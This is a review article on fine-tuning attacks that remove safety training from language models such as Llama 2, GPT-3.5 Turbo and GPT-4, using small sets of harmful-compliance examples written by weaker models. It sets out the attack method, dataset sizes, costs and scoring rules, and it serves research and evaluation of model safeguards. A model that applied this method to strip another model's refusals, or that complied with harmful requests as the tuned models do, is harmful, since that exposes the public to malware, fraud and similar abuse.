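# Fine-tuning attacks that remove safety training from language models using small datasets written by weaker models

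## Refusal training, fine-tuning and how their results are measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies that offer such models to the public also train them to decline some requests, such as those for malware or help with fraud. This is called safety training, and a reply that declines a request is a refusal. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a new and usually small dataset. Most people fine-tune a model to make it better at a particular job, such as answering customers in a company's house style, but fine-tuning can also remove the refusals. In a fine-tuning attack, someone pairs harmful requests with answers that fulfil them and trains a safety-trained model, the target model, on these harmful-compliance examples. A less capable model, the answer-writing model, can write the answers.

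### From predicting text to refusing requests

Training starts with pretraining. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well across a huge collection of text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that predicting the next token is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. For example, a pretrained model may continue a question with more questions, because the text it learned from includes lists of questions.

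Their remedy, which they applied to OpenAI's GPT-3, became the standard one. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 13,000 prompts, a step called instruction tuning. Contractors then ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which output people would prefer. In the last step, the language model generated answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's parameters to raise the scores. The ranking and reinforcement steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. This preference can hardly be due to greater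 knowledge in the smaller model, which had learned what sort of answer people wanted.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's technical report on the open-weight model of that name, describes using the same methods to teach refusals. (Anyone can download and change an open-weight model's parameters.) Annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, along with safe replies. After a few thousand such demonstrations, Meta switched to RLHF, with a reward model for safety alone. The researchers also had the model answer risky prompts under an instruction to be responsible, then trained it on those answers with the instruction removed. Their experiments on the amount of safety data used up to about 100,000 safety samples, alongside 900,000 for helpfulness. In one example from the report, an early version of the model wrote a scam email on request, while a version from after safety RLHF declined and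 explained why.

Refusal training makes one kind of reply more probable than another, but it does not find and delete the model's knowledge. Meta's researchers also chose not to remove toxic text from the pretraining data, partly because a model that has seen such text can be better at tasks like detecting hate speech. A classifier rated about 0.2% of the sampled documents as probably toxic. That figure does not estimate what the model could explain if it did not refuse, because toxic language is different from dangerous technical knowledge.

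*LIMA* (2023) introduced the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a model, and *LIMA* used 1,000. The hypothesis is still disputed. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that the supporting experiments mostly tested how models respond as chatbots, where a change of style can make a large difference, and leave open what later training does for reasoning or new knowledge. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to undefined terms, since some supporters point to how little data a model needs and others to how few parameters have to change. Fine-tuning attacks depend only on the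 weaker claim that safety training leaves in place at least some of the knowledge the model declines to give.

### What fine-tuning changes

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write out the calculation behind ordinary fine-tuning:

minimise over Δθ: Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ), for i = 1, …, m

Each of the m training examples has a request uᵢ, a target answer aᵢ and a system prompt sᵢ, which is a standing instruction that a developer places before the user's text. The safety-trained model has parameters θ, which training changes by Δθ. Here p is the probability that the changed model produces exactly the target answer. The negative logarithm of p falls as p rises, from about 4.6 at p = 0.01 to about 0.1 at p = 0.9. Training searches for the Δθ that minimizes the sum of these values over all m examples.

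In words, fine-tuning makes the dataset's answers more probable as replies to the dataset's requests. Honest customers and attackers both hope that the change extends to similar requests. The sum has no term for safety, so it treats an answer that fulfils a harmful request the same way as a harmless answer, and nothing in it preserves the model's earlier refusals. The formula also does not depend on who wrote aᵢ, so a weaker model can supply the answers.

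Fine-tuning every parameter of a large model takes a lot of computing power, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the usual way to reduce it. As Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues explain in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), LoRA freezes the original parameters and expresses the change to a layer as the product of two thinner matrices. In a hypothetical layer of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, full fine-tuning adjusts all one million. LoRA could instead train two matrices of 1,000 by 5 and 5 by 1,000, which contain 10,000 numbers in total and whose product has the same shape as the layer. Methods like LoRA typically train less than 1% of a model's parameters. In *TamperBench*, a framework for testing how well open-weight models keep their safeguards, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) list LoRA among the techniques that have enabled more people to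 modify models.

### Open weights and fine-tuning services

Attackers who use an open-weight model have its parameters, so they can choose the data and training method, try as often as they like, and edit the model's internals without any training. The developer has no influence over this after release. With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads a dataset, the provider trains a closed model on it in its own environment, and the customer can use the result but never sees the parameters. When Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's service for *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, they could set only the data and the number of passes through it.

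The provider of a fine-tuning service can inspect the dataset, alter the training, repair or reject the finished model, and monitor how customers use it. Hossain and colleagues sort defences along these lines. Defences applied during or after fine-tuning require the provider to run the process, so open-weight models can only have defences that the developer builds in before release. Tamper resistance is how well a model keeps its safeguards when someone changes its parameters. Qi and colleagues designed their attacks to apply to both fine-tuning services and open-weight models. The attacker chooses the training examples and otherwise uses the vendor's default method.

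### What counts as a successful attack

Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the tuned model fulfils. Each study has its own rule for what counts as fulfilling a request.

The simplest scoring method is keyword matching, in which a program searches the reply for refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Qi and colleagues instead gave GPT-4 the provider's usage policy, the request, the reply and a rubric, and had it grade the reply from 1 to 5. A grade of 1 means that the model declined or changed the subject, 2 that it gave a warning or only general information, 4 that it produced prohibited content without directly fulfilling the request, and 5 that it fully complied. Their harmfulness rate is the share of 330 test requests whose replies got a 5.

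*Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a violation rate on 200 questions from categories absent from its training data. Some replies began with a refusal and then answered anyway, so the researchers checked by hand the replies that remained after an automatic filter. Meta also uses the term "violation rate" in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), but for a developer's own measure, paired with a false refusal rate for harmless requests that the model wrongly declines. In the study by Zhan and colleagues, one author labelled replies as fully harmful, partially harmful or not harmful, without knowing which model had produced them. A partially harmful reply answers the request but tries to dissuade the user, and it counts as a success for the attack.

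The StrongREJECT score, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, runs from 0 to 1. A judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal and grades how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the formula out with its rescaling:

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

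Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is specificity and c is convincingness. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that is as vague and unconvincing as possible. Souly and colleagues wanted the score to reflect both a model's willingness to answer and its ability to do so.

In an invented example, a cookery website runs an assistant with one forbidden topic, a neighbour's secret marmalade recipe. A user asks for it, and the assistant replies, "Copying her recipe would be unethical, and I advise against it. She uses bitter oranges, sugar and a long, slow boil." The reply contains a warning and some real help, but no quantities or times.

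| Measure | How the marmalade reply fares | Result for 100 such replies |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | "Unethical" is on the list of refusal words | 0% |
| Top grade from a model judge (Qi and colleagues) | Partial help, so a grade below 5 | 0% |
| Violation rate (Yang and colleagues) | The assistant answers after its warning | 100% |
| Human labels (Zhan and colleagues) | Partially harmful, which counts | 100% |
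| StrongREJECT score (Souly and colleagues) | No refusal; say 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness | average of 0.5 |

Small details can reverse these results. If the assistant had written "unkind" instead of "unethical", keyword matching would have given 100%. The StrongREJECT figure is an average, so 0.5 could also mean that half the replies were perfect and half were refusals. Some researchers turn it into a percentage. Nguyen and colleagues count a reply as a success when its score exceeds 0.5, so the marmalade reply would narrowly fail to count.

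Real data show gaps of the same size. Qi and colleagues applied five measures to the same replies from one fine-tuned model. Perspective API, a tool for detecting toxic language, flagged 1.5% of them, OpenAI's moderation tool 10.3%, keyword matching 77.0% and the GPT-4 judge 88.8%. The low figures come largely from tools that look for abusive or explicit language, which a polite explanation of a crime doesn't contain. Yang and colleagues found a violation rate of 99.5% for one model, but their human graders put only 76% of its replies in the worst of five grades of harm.

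Researchers who study jailbreaks, which change the prompt but not the model's parameters, have looked at the problem more systematically. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that 23 did not define harm. When they graded one set of replies from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 and 1.3% when only the top grade counted. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into rarely used languages. Its success rate was 96.0% under keyword matching but 2.7% under StrongREJECT criteria, and many replies from one of the models only translated the request back into English. *SoK* (2025), a review of prompt attacks, warns that checking for refusal phrases can also cause the opposite error, by missing a harmful reply that opens with a disclaimer.

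The choice of test requests affects results as much as the scoring rule does. Without any fine-tuning, GPT-4 complied with 4 of the 59 requests that Zhan and colleagues used, including one for an email promoting payday loans, and it is not obvious that a model should refuse that request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) similarly questions whether the requests were harmful in jailbreak studies where ordinary models score high before any attack. Results also depend on the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 independent attempts have about a 60% chance of at least one success.

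The percentages are still useful for detecting large differences. All eight evaluators that Wan and colleagues compared scored an attack that disables refusal inside the model far higher than one that adds text to the prompt, though the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points. A jump from almost no compliance to almost complete compliance will still appear with a different evaluator, but a five-point difference between two papers may come entirely from how the responses were judged.

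### Why ability needs its own test

A model damaged by fine-tuning may stop refusing simply because it no longer produces sensible replies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw this in models they had tuned on harmless multiple-choice questions. The models answered safety questions with single characters, and Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, labelled many of these replies unsafe.

An attack's success rate should be read alongside a utility benchmark, a test of ordinary ability that researchers run before and after the attack. A common choice is MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Yang and colleagues argue that writing malicious software or convincing fake news takes skill, so a model that has lost its skills is of little use to an attacker. Hossain and colleagues consider only attacks that lower a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a related test, by at most 10%. They found that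 without this limit, some models scored as very harmful on StrongREJECT even though their abilities had collapsed. A steady MMLU score indicates that general knowledge survived the tuning, but not whether the answers to harmful requests are correct.

### The expectation in mid-2023

In the summer of 2023, model providers were encouraging customers to fine-tune. Meta's guide to Llama 2 recommended it for custom products, and OpenAI had just opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning. The providers had done their safety work beforehand and expected customised versions to inherit it. Qi and colleagues describe the safety methods of the time as made for users who can only send prompts to a fixed model. They give the example of a developer who tunes a chatbot for a school, trusts the original safety training and takes no precautions of his own. There was also some reason to hope that stronger models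 would keep their safety training better than weaker ones, which Zhan and colleagues set out to test on GPT-4. By October 2023, two research groups had tested whether safety training survives fine-tuning, using datasets of at most a hundred examples of compliance with harmful requests.

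## October 2023: a hundred examples undo refusal training

Both groups found that refusal training mostly does not survive fine-tuning. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, dates the paper by Yang and colleagues to 4 October 2023. Qi and colleagues published theirs the same month, and a third study, which included a model with 70 billion parameters, followed on 31 October. All three used the models and fine-tuning services of 2023, and their percentages apply to those systems.

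### Ten examples for less than twenty cents

Qi and colleagues attacked the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, which they tuned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They also attacked Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters and the smallest chat model in Meta's Llama 2 family. Their training data came from Anthropic's collection of conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful output from a language model. They drew 10, 50 or 100 examples and reduced each to a single request and answer. They checked by hand that every example was harmful and made sure that none appeared in the test.

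The 330 test requests covered 11 categories that OpenAI's usage policy restricts, such as malware, fraud and political campaigning, with 30 requests in each. The researchers left out legal advice, medical advice and high-risk government decisions, which the policy also restricts, because OpenAI's unmodified models already answered most such requests. The rates below count only replies that got GPT-4's top grade.

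| Target model | Before tuning | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and raised the number of fully harmful replies from about 6 to about 293 out of 330. Another ninety examples added only about ten more such replies. Llama-2-7b-Chat needed more data, and its rate of fully harmful replies levelled off at around 80% with 50 examples. Its average grade after 100 examples was 4.54, so the replies that missed the top grade must have averaged about 2.7, which suggests a mixture of refusals and partial answers.

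To check GPT-4's grading, four of the researchers graded 400 replies themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.54 on the five-grade scale and 0.79 when replies were simply classed as harmful or not. The published rates count only replies with the top grade, so they depend on the five-grade scale, where agreement was lower. Grading errors could move a rate by several points, but they could hardly account for the difference between 2% and 89%.

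The researchers also repeated the test on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, and scored the replies by keyword matching. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the attack success rate rose from 0.4% to 85.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0% to 95.6% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. This reversed the ranking from the researchers' own test, where GPT-3.5 Turbo was the more compliant model. Either the requests or the scoring rule could have caused the reversal, so the ranking of the two models is not reliable.

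GPT-3.5 Turbo kept most of its general ability. On MT-Bench, which rates a chatbot's answers from 1 to 10, its score fell from 8.00 to 7.46 after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, still well above the 6.86 of the unmodified 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. On seven legal tasks, the tuned model did better at the three that call for free-form answers and worse at the four that call for yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers. In one of those four, the share of correct answers dropped from 70.9% to 59.8%.

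The researchers had adjusted every parameter of Llama-2-7b-Chat. When they repeated the 100-example attack with LoRA, which trains far fewer parameters, the harmfulness rate was 80.6%, almost the same as with full fine-tuning. Two other methods that train few parameters produced rates of 67.6% and 42.4%.

### Harmless data also weakens refusals

Some of this damage could come from fine-tuning as such, whatever the dataset contains. Qi and colleagues tested this with Alpaca, a widely used set of about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with answers by text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model. They first removed 1,902 examples that had to do with safety, to imitate a customer who takes no precautions. Training on the rest raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8% and that of Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 16.1%. (The unmodified GPT-3.5 Turbo starts at 5.5% here and at 1.8% in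 the attack because each dataset came with its own system prompt.)

Other harmless datasets gave similar results. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks, raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 4.5% to 23.9% and that of Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.6% to 12.1%. Training the Llama model to discuss images raised its rate from 0% to 18.8%. After fine-tuning, the models consistently complied more readily with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. The researchers suggest that the original safety data may have covered these topics less well, though they also consider an imbalance in the pretraining text as a possible cause.

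About 50,000 harmless examples therefore did much less to GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals than ten harmful ones. The effect of harmless examples also varies more with the test and the training settings. On AdvBench, the Llama model tuned on Alpaca complied with only 5.2% of requests. More aggressive training than Meta recommended raised its compliance rate on the researchers' own test to as much as 46.4%. Repeating the Alpaca data several times lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 23.0%, perhaps because the model had become worse at answering anything. Alpaca did reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's general ability more than the harmful examples had, to an MT-Bench score of 6.68.

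Qi and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the unintended loss of safety. The model may forget part of its safety training as it learns something new, or training only for helpfulness may weaken its tendency to refuse. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. In another attack, they wrote ten examples designed to make the model obedient, without explicitly harmful content. Fine-tuning on these raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. Harmless-looking data can evidently do as much damage as openly harmful data if it is designed to. The researchers also tried several safeguards, including adding refusals to the training data, which reduced the damage but did not fully restore the original safety.

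### Questions from GPT-4 and answers from an older model

Yang and colleagues had language models write their examples, whereas Qi and colleagues used examples that people had already collected. Yang's team gave GPT-4 descriptions of 13 restricted uses from OpenAI's policy and had it write questions that the policy would not let it answer. After removing duplicates, they had 11,692 questions. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-001, then wrote two answers to each. The researchers chose this model because it would readily answer sensitive questions and paying people to do so would have been expensive. They also expected the target model to learn more easily from a model's prose, which is more predictable than human writing, without losing other abilities.

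The researchers selected varied sets of 50, 100, 500 and 2,000 pairs from the resulting 23,384. People checked the set of 100 to make sure the answers were meaningful, and made small grammar corrections. The targets were eight open-weight chat models from five organisations, and the attack took no more than one hour of GPU time. The 200 test questions covered illegal activity, hate speech and malware, topics absent from the training sets.

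| Target model | Examples in its original safety training | Violation rate before | Violation rate after 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100,000 | 0.0% | 98.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 100,000 | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | unknown | 25.5% | 99.0% |
| Baichuan 2-7B-Chat | 200,000 | 18.0% | 98.0% |
| Baichuan 2-13B-Chat | 200,000 | 19.0% | 99.5% |
| InternLM-7B-Chat | 70,000 | 14.0% | 99.0% |
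| Vicuna-7B | 125,000 | 18.0% | 99.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 125,000 | 8.0% | 98.5% |

The models' scores started far apart and ended within 1.5 points of one another. Baichuan's 200,000 safety examples gave it no visible advantage over InternLM, which had 70,000. A small difference could still exist. Every model ended close to 100%, so this test cannot show whether some would have resisted a weaker attack for longer.

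On Llama-2-13B-Chat the researchers varied the number of training pairs:

| Training pairs | 0 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 0.0% | 93.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fine-tuning on 50 pairs produced almost the whole effect, with a rate of 93.0%. People had corrected a few sentences in the set of 100 pairs, so that result does not come from raw machine output. But the paper describes hand-checking only for that set, so the 50 pairs apparently went without it. The corrections may have improved the data slightly, but the attack did not depend on them.

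The training and test topics are less separate than they sound. The ten training categories included fraud and physical harm, which border on the test topics of illegal activity and malware. One of the paper's sample questions under physical harm is about hacking. The training categories also included legal, financial and health advice, with sample questions about how to evict a tenant legally and how to treat chronic pain. These are similar to the requests that Qi and colleagues dropped from their test because models answered them anyway. The number of training pairs that contradicted the targets' safety training may therefore have been well below 100.

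Narrowing the topics made little difference either. Yang and colleagues kept the number of pairs at 100 and drew them from two, four, eight or ten categories. OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text from 0 to 1, gave the resulting replies an average of 0.0138 with two categories and 0.0153 with ten. The tool misses most politely worded harm, so these scores are a better guide to how little the number of categories mattered than to how harmful the replies were. Two people graded replies from the 13-billion-parameter Llama model tuned on 100 pairs and put 94% of them in the two worst of five grades.

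#### Abilities, languages and longer conversations

Yang and colleagues ran each model through six utility benchmarks before and after the attack, covering factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, reading comprehension, common sense and questions in several languages. Changes in the models' average scores ranged from a 1.0-point drop to a 2.6-point gain. Individual scores changed more. Llama-2-13B-Chat fell from 43.1 to 40.6 in mathematics, and Baichuan 2-7B-Chat fell from 74.1 to 67.8 in common sense while gaining almost 8 points in reasoning. The researchers suggest that safety training had suppressed some abilities and that the attack restored them. The gains and losses could also come from noise or from changes in how the models format their answers, and the researchers did not test these explanations against one another. Larger training sets lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests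 whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

All the training pairs were in English. To see whether the attack also worked in other languages, the researchers machine-translated the 200 test questions into Chinese and French and gave them to two models.

| Target model | Chinese, before | Chinese, after | French, before | French, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 19.5% | 98.5% | 19.0% | 92.5% |
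| Baichuan 2-13B-Chat | 7.0% | 88.0% | 17.5% | 97.0% |

The unmodified Llama model had complied with none of the English questions but with almost a fifth of the translated ones, so its safety training was already weaker outside English. The attack removed most of what was left, even though its training data had no examples in either of the other two languages. A safety evaluation in one language can therefore miss failures in another, both before and after fine-tuning.

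Each training example was also a single exchange, but real users ask follow-up questions. Two people held conversations of up to four turns with the tuned models, starting from 30 questions the models had answered harmfully. In 28 of the 30, the second answer was also harmful, and the share declined only slightly in the third and fourth turns. The researchers believe the models had kept their ability to hold a conversation from their original training and now used it without refusing.

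### The same result at 70 billion parameters

Yang and colleagues attacked no models larger than 13 billion parameters because they lacked the hardware. Refusals matter more in bigger models, which are generally more capable, and Meta's largest Llama 2 model was the most capable open-weight model at its release. At the end of October, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) showed that this model's size did not protect it in practice. The team combined LoRA with a method for storing the model's frozen parameters at lower precision, so they needed only one GPU. Their budget of less than $200 covered both renting the GPU and generating the training data.

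The tuned 70-billion-parameter model refused 5 of the 520 requests in AdvBench. AdvBench is repetitive (24 of its instructions are versions of the same request), so the researchers also built their own test, using GPT-4 to expand their seed questions into 783 requests in seven categories. The original model refused 744 of these (95%), and the tuned model refused 5 (0.6%). The researchers counted refusals by keyword matching. For the tuned model on the second test, a person also read every reply and added the refusals that keyword matching had missed.

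The researchers later added 103 requests about copyright, a topic absent from their training data, to their test set. The tuned model's overall refusal rate rose to 1.9%, which implies roughly a dozen refusals among the copyright requests. The loss of refusals had therefore spread to copyright, though less completely. Many of these requests were fairly harmless, so they are a weak test of how far it had spread.

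A simple jailbreak that changed only the prompt reduced the original Llama 2 models' refusal rate on AdvBench to between 35% and 55%. With the same prompt, the fine-tuned models with 7 and 70 billion parameters refused nothing. A developer who had tested only prompt-based attacks would therefore have underestimated what someone with access to the parameters could do.

The 70-billion-parameter model did not lose ability on either of two tests. Its score rose from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. A 2024 revision of the paper adds Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, whose scores on the two tests fell by less than 0.01.

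Lermen and colleagues kept their dataset and the altered models private to prevent misuse, and the paper does not give the number of training examples. It is good evidence that safety training can be removed cheaply from a large model, but without that number it cannot show that a small dataset is enough. The researchers concluded that developers should assess what fine-tuning could do to a model before making its parameters public, since nobody can recall it afterward. In their Alignment Forum summary, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training*, they also encouraged Meta to reconsider its policy of publishing its powerful models. Yang and colleagues had much the same evidence but continued to support open release and asked for better safeguards.

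### Comparing the three designs

| | Qi and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Lermen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the target | Fine-tuning service and open weights | Open weights | Open weights |
| Training data | Examples that people had collected | Model-written; people corrected the set of 100 | Synthetic, unpublished |
| Number of examples | 10 to 100 | 50 to 2,000 | Not stated |
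| Test | 330 requests in 11 categories | 200 questions in 3 categories | 520 and 783 requests |
| What counts as success | Top grade from GPT-4 | A violating answer, even after an initial refusal | No refusal |

The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model appears in all three studies. After 100 examples, its rate was 80.0% for Qi and colleagues and 98.5% for Yang and colleagues. The choice of test and scoring rule can account for most of that gap. When Qi and colleagues gave their tuned model the AdvBench requests and used keyword matching, the figure rose from 80.0% to 95.6% with no change to the model. Nobody ran the two datasets under the same conditions, so the results don't show whether the machine-written data worked better.

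For the same reason, Lermen and colleagues' refusal rate of 0.6% does not mean their model fulfilled 99.4% of the requests. Qi and colleagues' stricter grading partly addresses this problem, but neither GPT-4 nor the human graders tested whether the replies' instructions would work. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for how serious or practical the harm is, and that judging this would take experts in each field.

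Although the three teams used different data and different tests, refusals nearly vanished in every model they attacked, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The tuned models did about as well as before on most ability tests, so damage to the models does not explain the missing refusals. The claim that 100 examples or fewer are enough rests on only two of the studies, though they used very different data. Only Qi and colleagues also tuned models on harmless data for comparison, and they found that part of the loss can occur without any harmful examples.

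The cost of removing safety training has since fallen. *Badllama 3* (July 2024) put it at under $2.50 for a 70-billion-parameter model of the next Llama generation, compared with the budget of almost $200 the year before. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (March 2026) still lists fine-tuning on small, selected datasets among the ways to undermine a safety-trained model.

The evidence from October 2023 is suggestive but incomplete on whether answers written by a weaker model can undo a stronger model's refusal training. Yang and colleagues used answers from text-davinci-001, a model much older than GPT-4, but their targets were open-weight models of modest size, and they did not measure whether text-davinci-001 was less capable than those targets. None of the three teams kept the questions fixed and varied the model that answered them. They also did not target GPT-4, the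 strongest model OpenAI then offered, which Zhan and colleagues studied in November.

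## November 2023: data written by a weaker model removes GPT-4's refusals

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI was preparing to let customers fine-tune GPT-4. Before the release, Zhan and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Stanford red-teamed the service, attacking it as outside testers to find weaknesses. They wanted to know whether GPT-4 would resist attacks better than the models in the October studies.

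The team also wanted to use answers from a model weaker than the target, much as Yang and colleagues had used text-davinci-001 against smaller models. This matters in practice because an attacker who wants a compliant GPT-4 doesn't already have one to write the training data. Zhan and colleagues presented the work at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in June 2024.

### From 598 requests to 340 training pairs

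The researchers started with 598 requests that break OpenAI's terms of service. They took 520 from AdvBench, a public dataset that Qi et al. and Lermen et al. had used as a test. Three undergraduate research assistants wrote the other 78 to violate each point of OpenAI's usage policy, except for sexual material involving children, which local law forbids.

The team held back 59 requests for the test. An uncensored version of Llama 2 70B answered the other 539. One of the researchers then read the answers and threw out those that were not harmful.

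| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Requests that break the terms of service | 598 |
| Held back for the test | 59 |
| Answered by the uncensored Llama 2 70B | 539 |
| Discarded because the answer was not harmful | 199 |
| Pairs kept for training | 340 |

The 340 pairs came to 87,743 tokens, about 258 per pair, or roughly two paragraphs each. The team uploaded them to OpenAI's fine-tuning service and tuned GPT-4 and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

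The researchers discarded 37% of the answers, so even a model without refusals often failed to produce what they wanted. The paper does not break down the failures, but some answers may have been evasive and others merely useless. Weaker models can write the training examples automatically, as the abstract says, but a person then chose which answers to keep. Nobody tuned GPT-4 on all 539 answers, so it is unknown how much that selection mattered. The effect may be small, since Yang and colleagues' set of 50 pairs worked well on a 13-billion-parameter model, apparently without any human check, though GPT-4 is a very different target.

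### Fifty-six requests out of 59

The team put the 59 test requests to GPT-4 before and after tuning, and one researcher labelled the replies blind.

| Model | Requests fulfilled | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, unmodified | 4 of 59 | 6.8% | 2.7% to 16.2% |
| GPT-4, unmodified | 4 of 59 | 6.8% | 2.7% to 16.2% |
| GPT-4, fine-tuned | 56 of 59 | 94.9% | 86.1% to 98.3% |

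The paper gives the success rates without intervals, but they are easy to work out. The textbook formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which for 56 out of 59 produces a range of 89.3% to 100.5%. A rate above 100% is impossible, and the formula is known to behave badly when a sample is small and a rate is close to 0% or 100%. Wilson's formula avoids the problem:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

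Here p is the observed rate (56/59), n is the number of requests (59) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 86.1% to 98.3%, so the "95%" in the abstract could have been 88% or 98% with a different sample of requests. The tuned and untuned models still clearly differ, since their intervals are 70 points apart at their closest.

Both unmodified models complied with the same four requests: an article promoting gambling, tax advice, an email for a multi-level marketing scheme and an email advertising payday loans. The researchers doubted that any of these except the tax advice violated OpenAI's terms. So before the attack, GPT-4 refused almost everything it clearly should have, usually with the same short sentence.

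The interval accounts only for sampling error and assumes that the 59 requests are independent of one another, which they probably are not. One version of the paper counts 69 of the assistants' own requests among the 539, which would leave only 9 of them for the test, with the other 50 coming from AdvBench. AdvBench is repetitive, so the 59 requests may provide rather less information than 59 independent ones, and an interval that accounted for this would be somewhat wider.

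The repetition causes a second problem. Training and test requests came from the same two pools, so some test requests may differ from a training request in little more than wording. The 94.9% success rate therefore shows that the fine-tuned GPT-4 complies with requests of the same kind as those it was trained on. A smaller experiment in the paper examines how far this compliance extends to other kinds of requests.

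The 56 successes include partially harmful replies, which answer the request but discourage the user. Counting them is defensible because the user gets the information either way, but it is more generous than Qi and colleagues' rule of counting only the top grade. The paper's main result does not separate partial from full compliance. Under the pessimistic assumption that half of the 56 were only partial, the rate of full compliance would still be 28 out of 59, or 47%, compared with at most 6.8% before tuning.

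The blinding was also imperfect, because most of the unmodified GPT-4's replies were an identical refusal, so the person labelling them could usually guess which model had written a reply. This hardly matters for telling a flat refusal from a page of instructions, but it could affect the labels of hedged or vague replies, where choosing between "partially harmful" and "not harmful" takes judgement and only one person did the labelling.

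The team also tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same data, but the paper gives no success rate for it, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-4 was any less susceptible to the attack. The hope that stronger models would be less susceptible was wrong if it meant that GPT-4 would keep its refusals. GPT-4 may still need somewhat more data or give somewhat more hedged answers than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but this remains untested.

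### Thirty examples and sixteen harder requests

In an appendix, Zhan and colleagues report fine-tuning GPT-4 on randomly chosen fractions of the 340 pairs. The smallest fraction they discuss is 10%, or 34 pairs. All the tuned models gave harmful answers to nearly 100% of the test requests, and the researchers conclude that about 30 examples are enough to remove the protections.

However, the model tuned on 10% of the data gave partially harmful answers more often than the models tuned on larger sets. It answered but was more likely to add a warning. The success rate doesn't show this difference between 34 pairs and 340, because it is already near its ceiling and counts both kinds of answer alike. If it counted only full compliance, the additional 306 pairs would have had a visible effect. Qi and colleagues scored Llama-2-7b-Chat that way, and its rate rose well above the level reached with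 ten examples.

In the other experiment, the researchers tested the tuned GPT-4 on 16 requests unlike those in the training data. The requests sought specific and particularly dangerous information that the uncensored Llama model probably could not supply. GPT-4 answered 10 directly, and the other six needed further prompting.

Ten out of 16 is 62.5%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 82%. That whole interval lies below the main test's, which starts at 86%. This suggests that the loss of refusals was less complete for requests far from the training data, though 16 hand-picked requests are too few to establish that. The researchers interpret the result to mean that tuning on fairly ordinary forbidden requests made the model generally willing to comply, and that this willingness carried over unevenly to worse requests.

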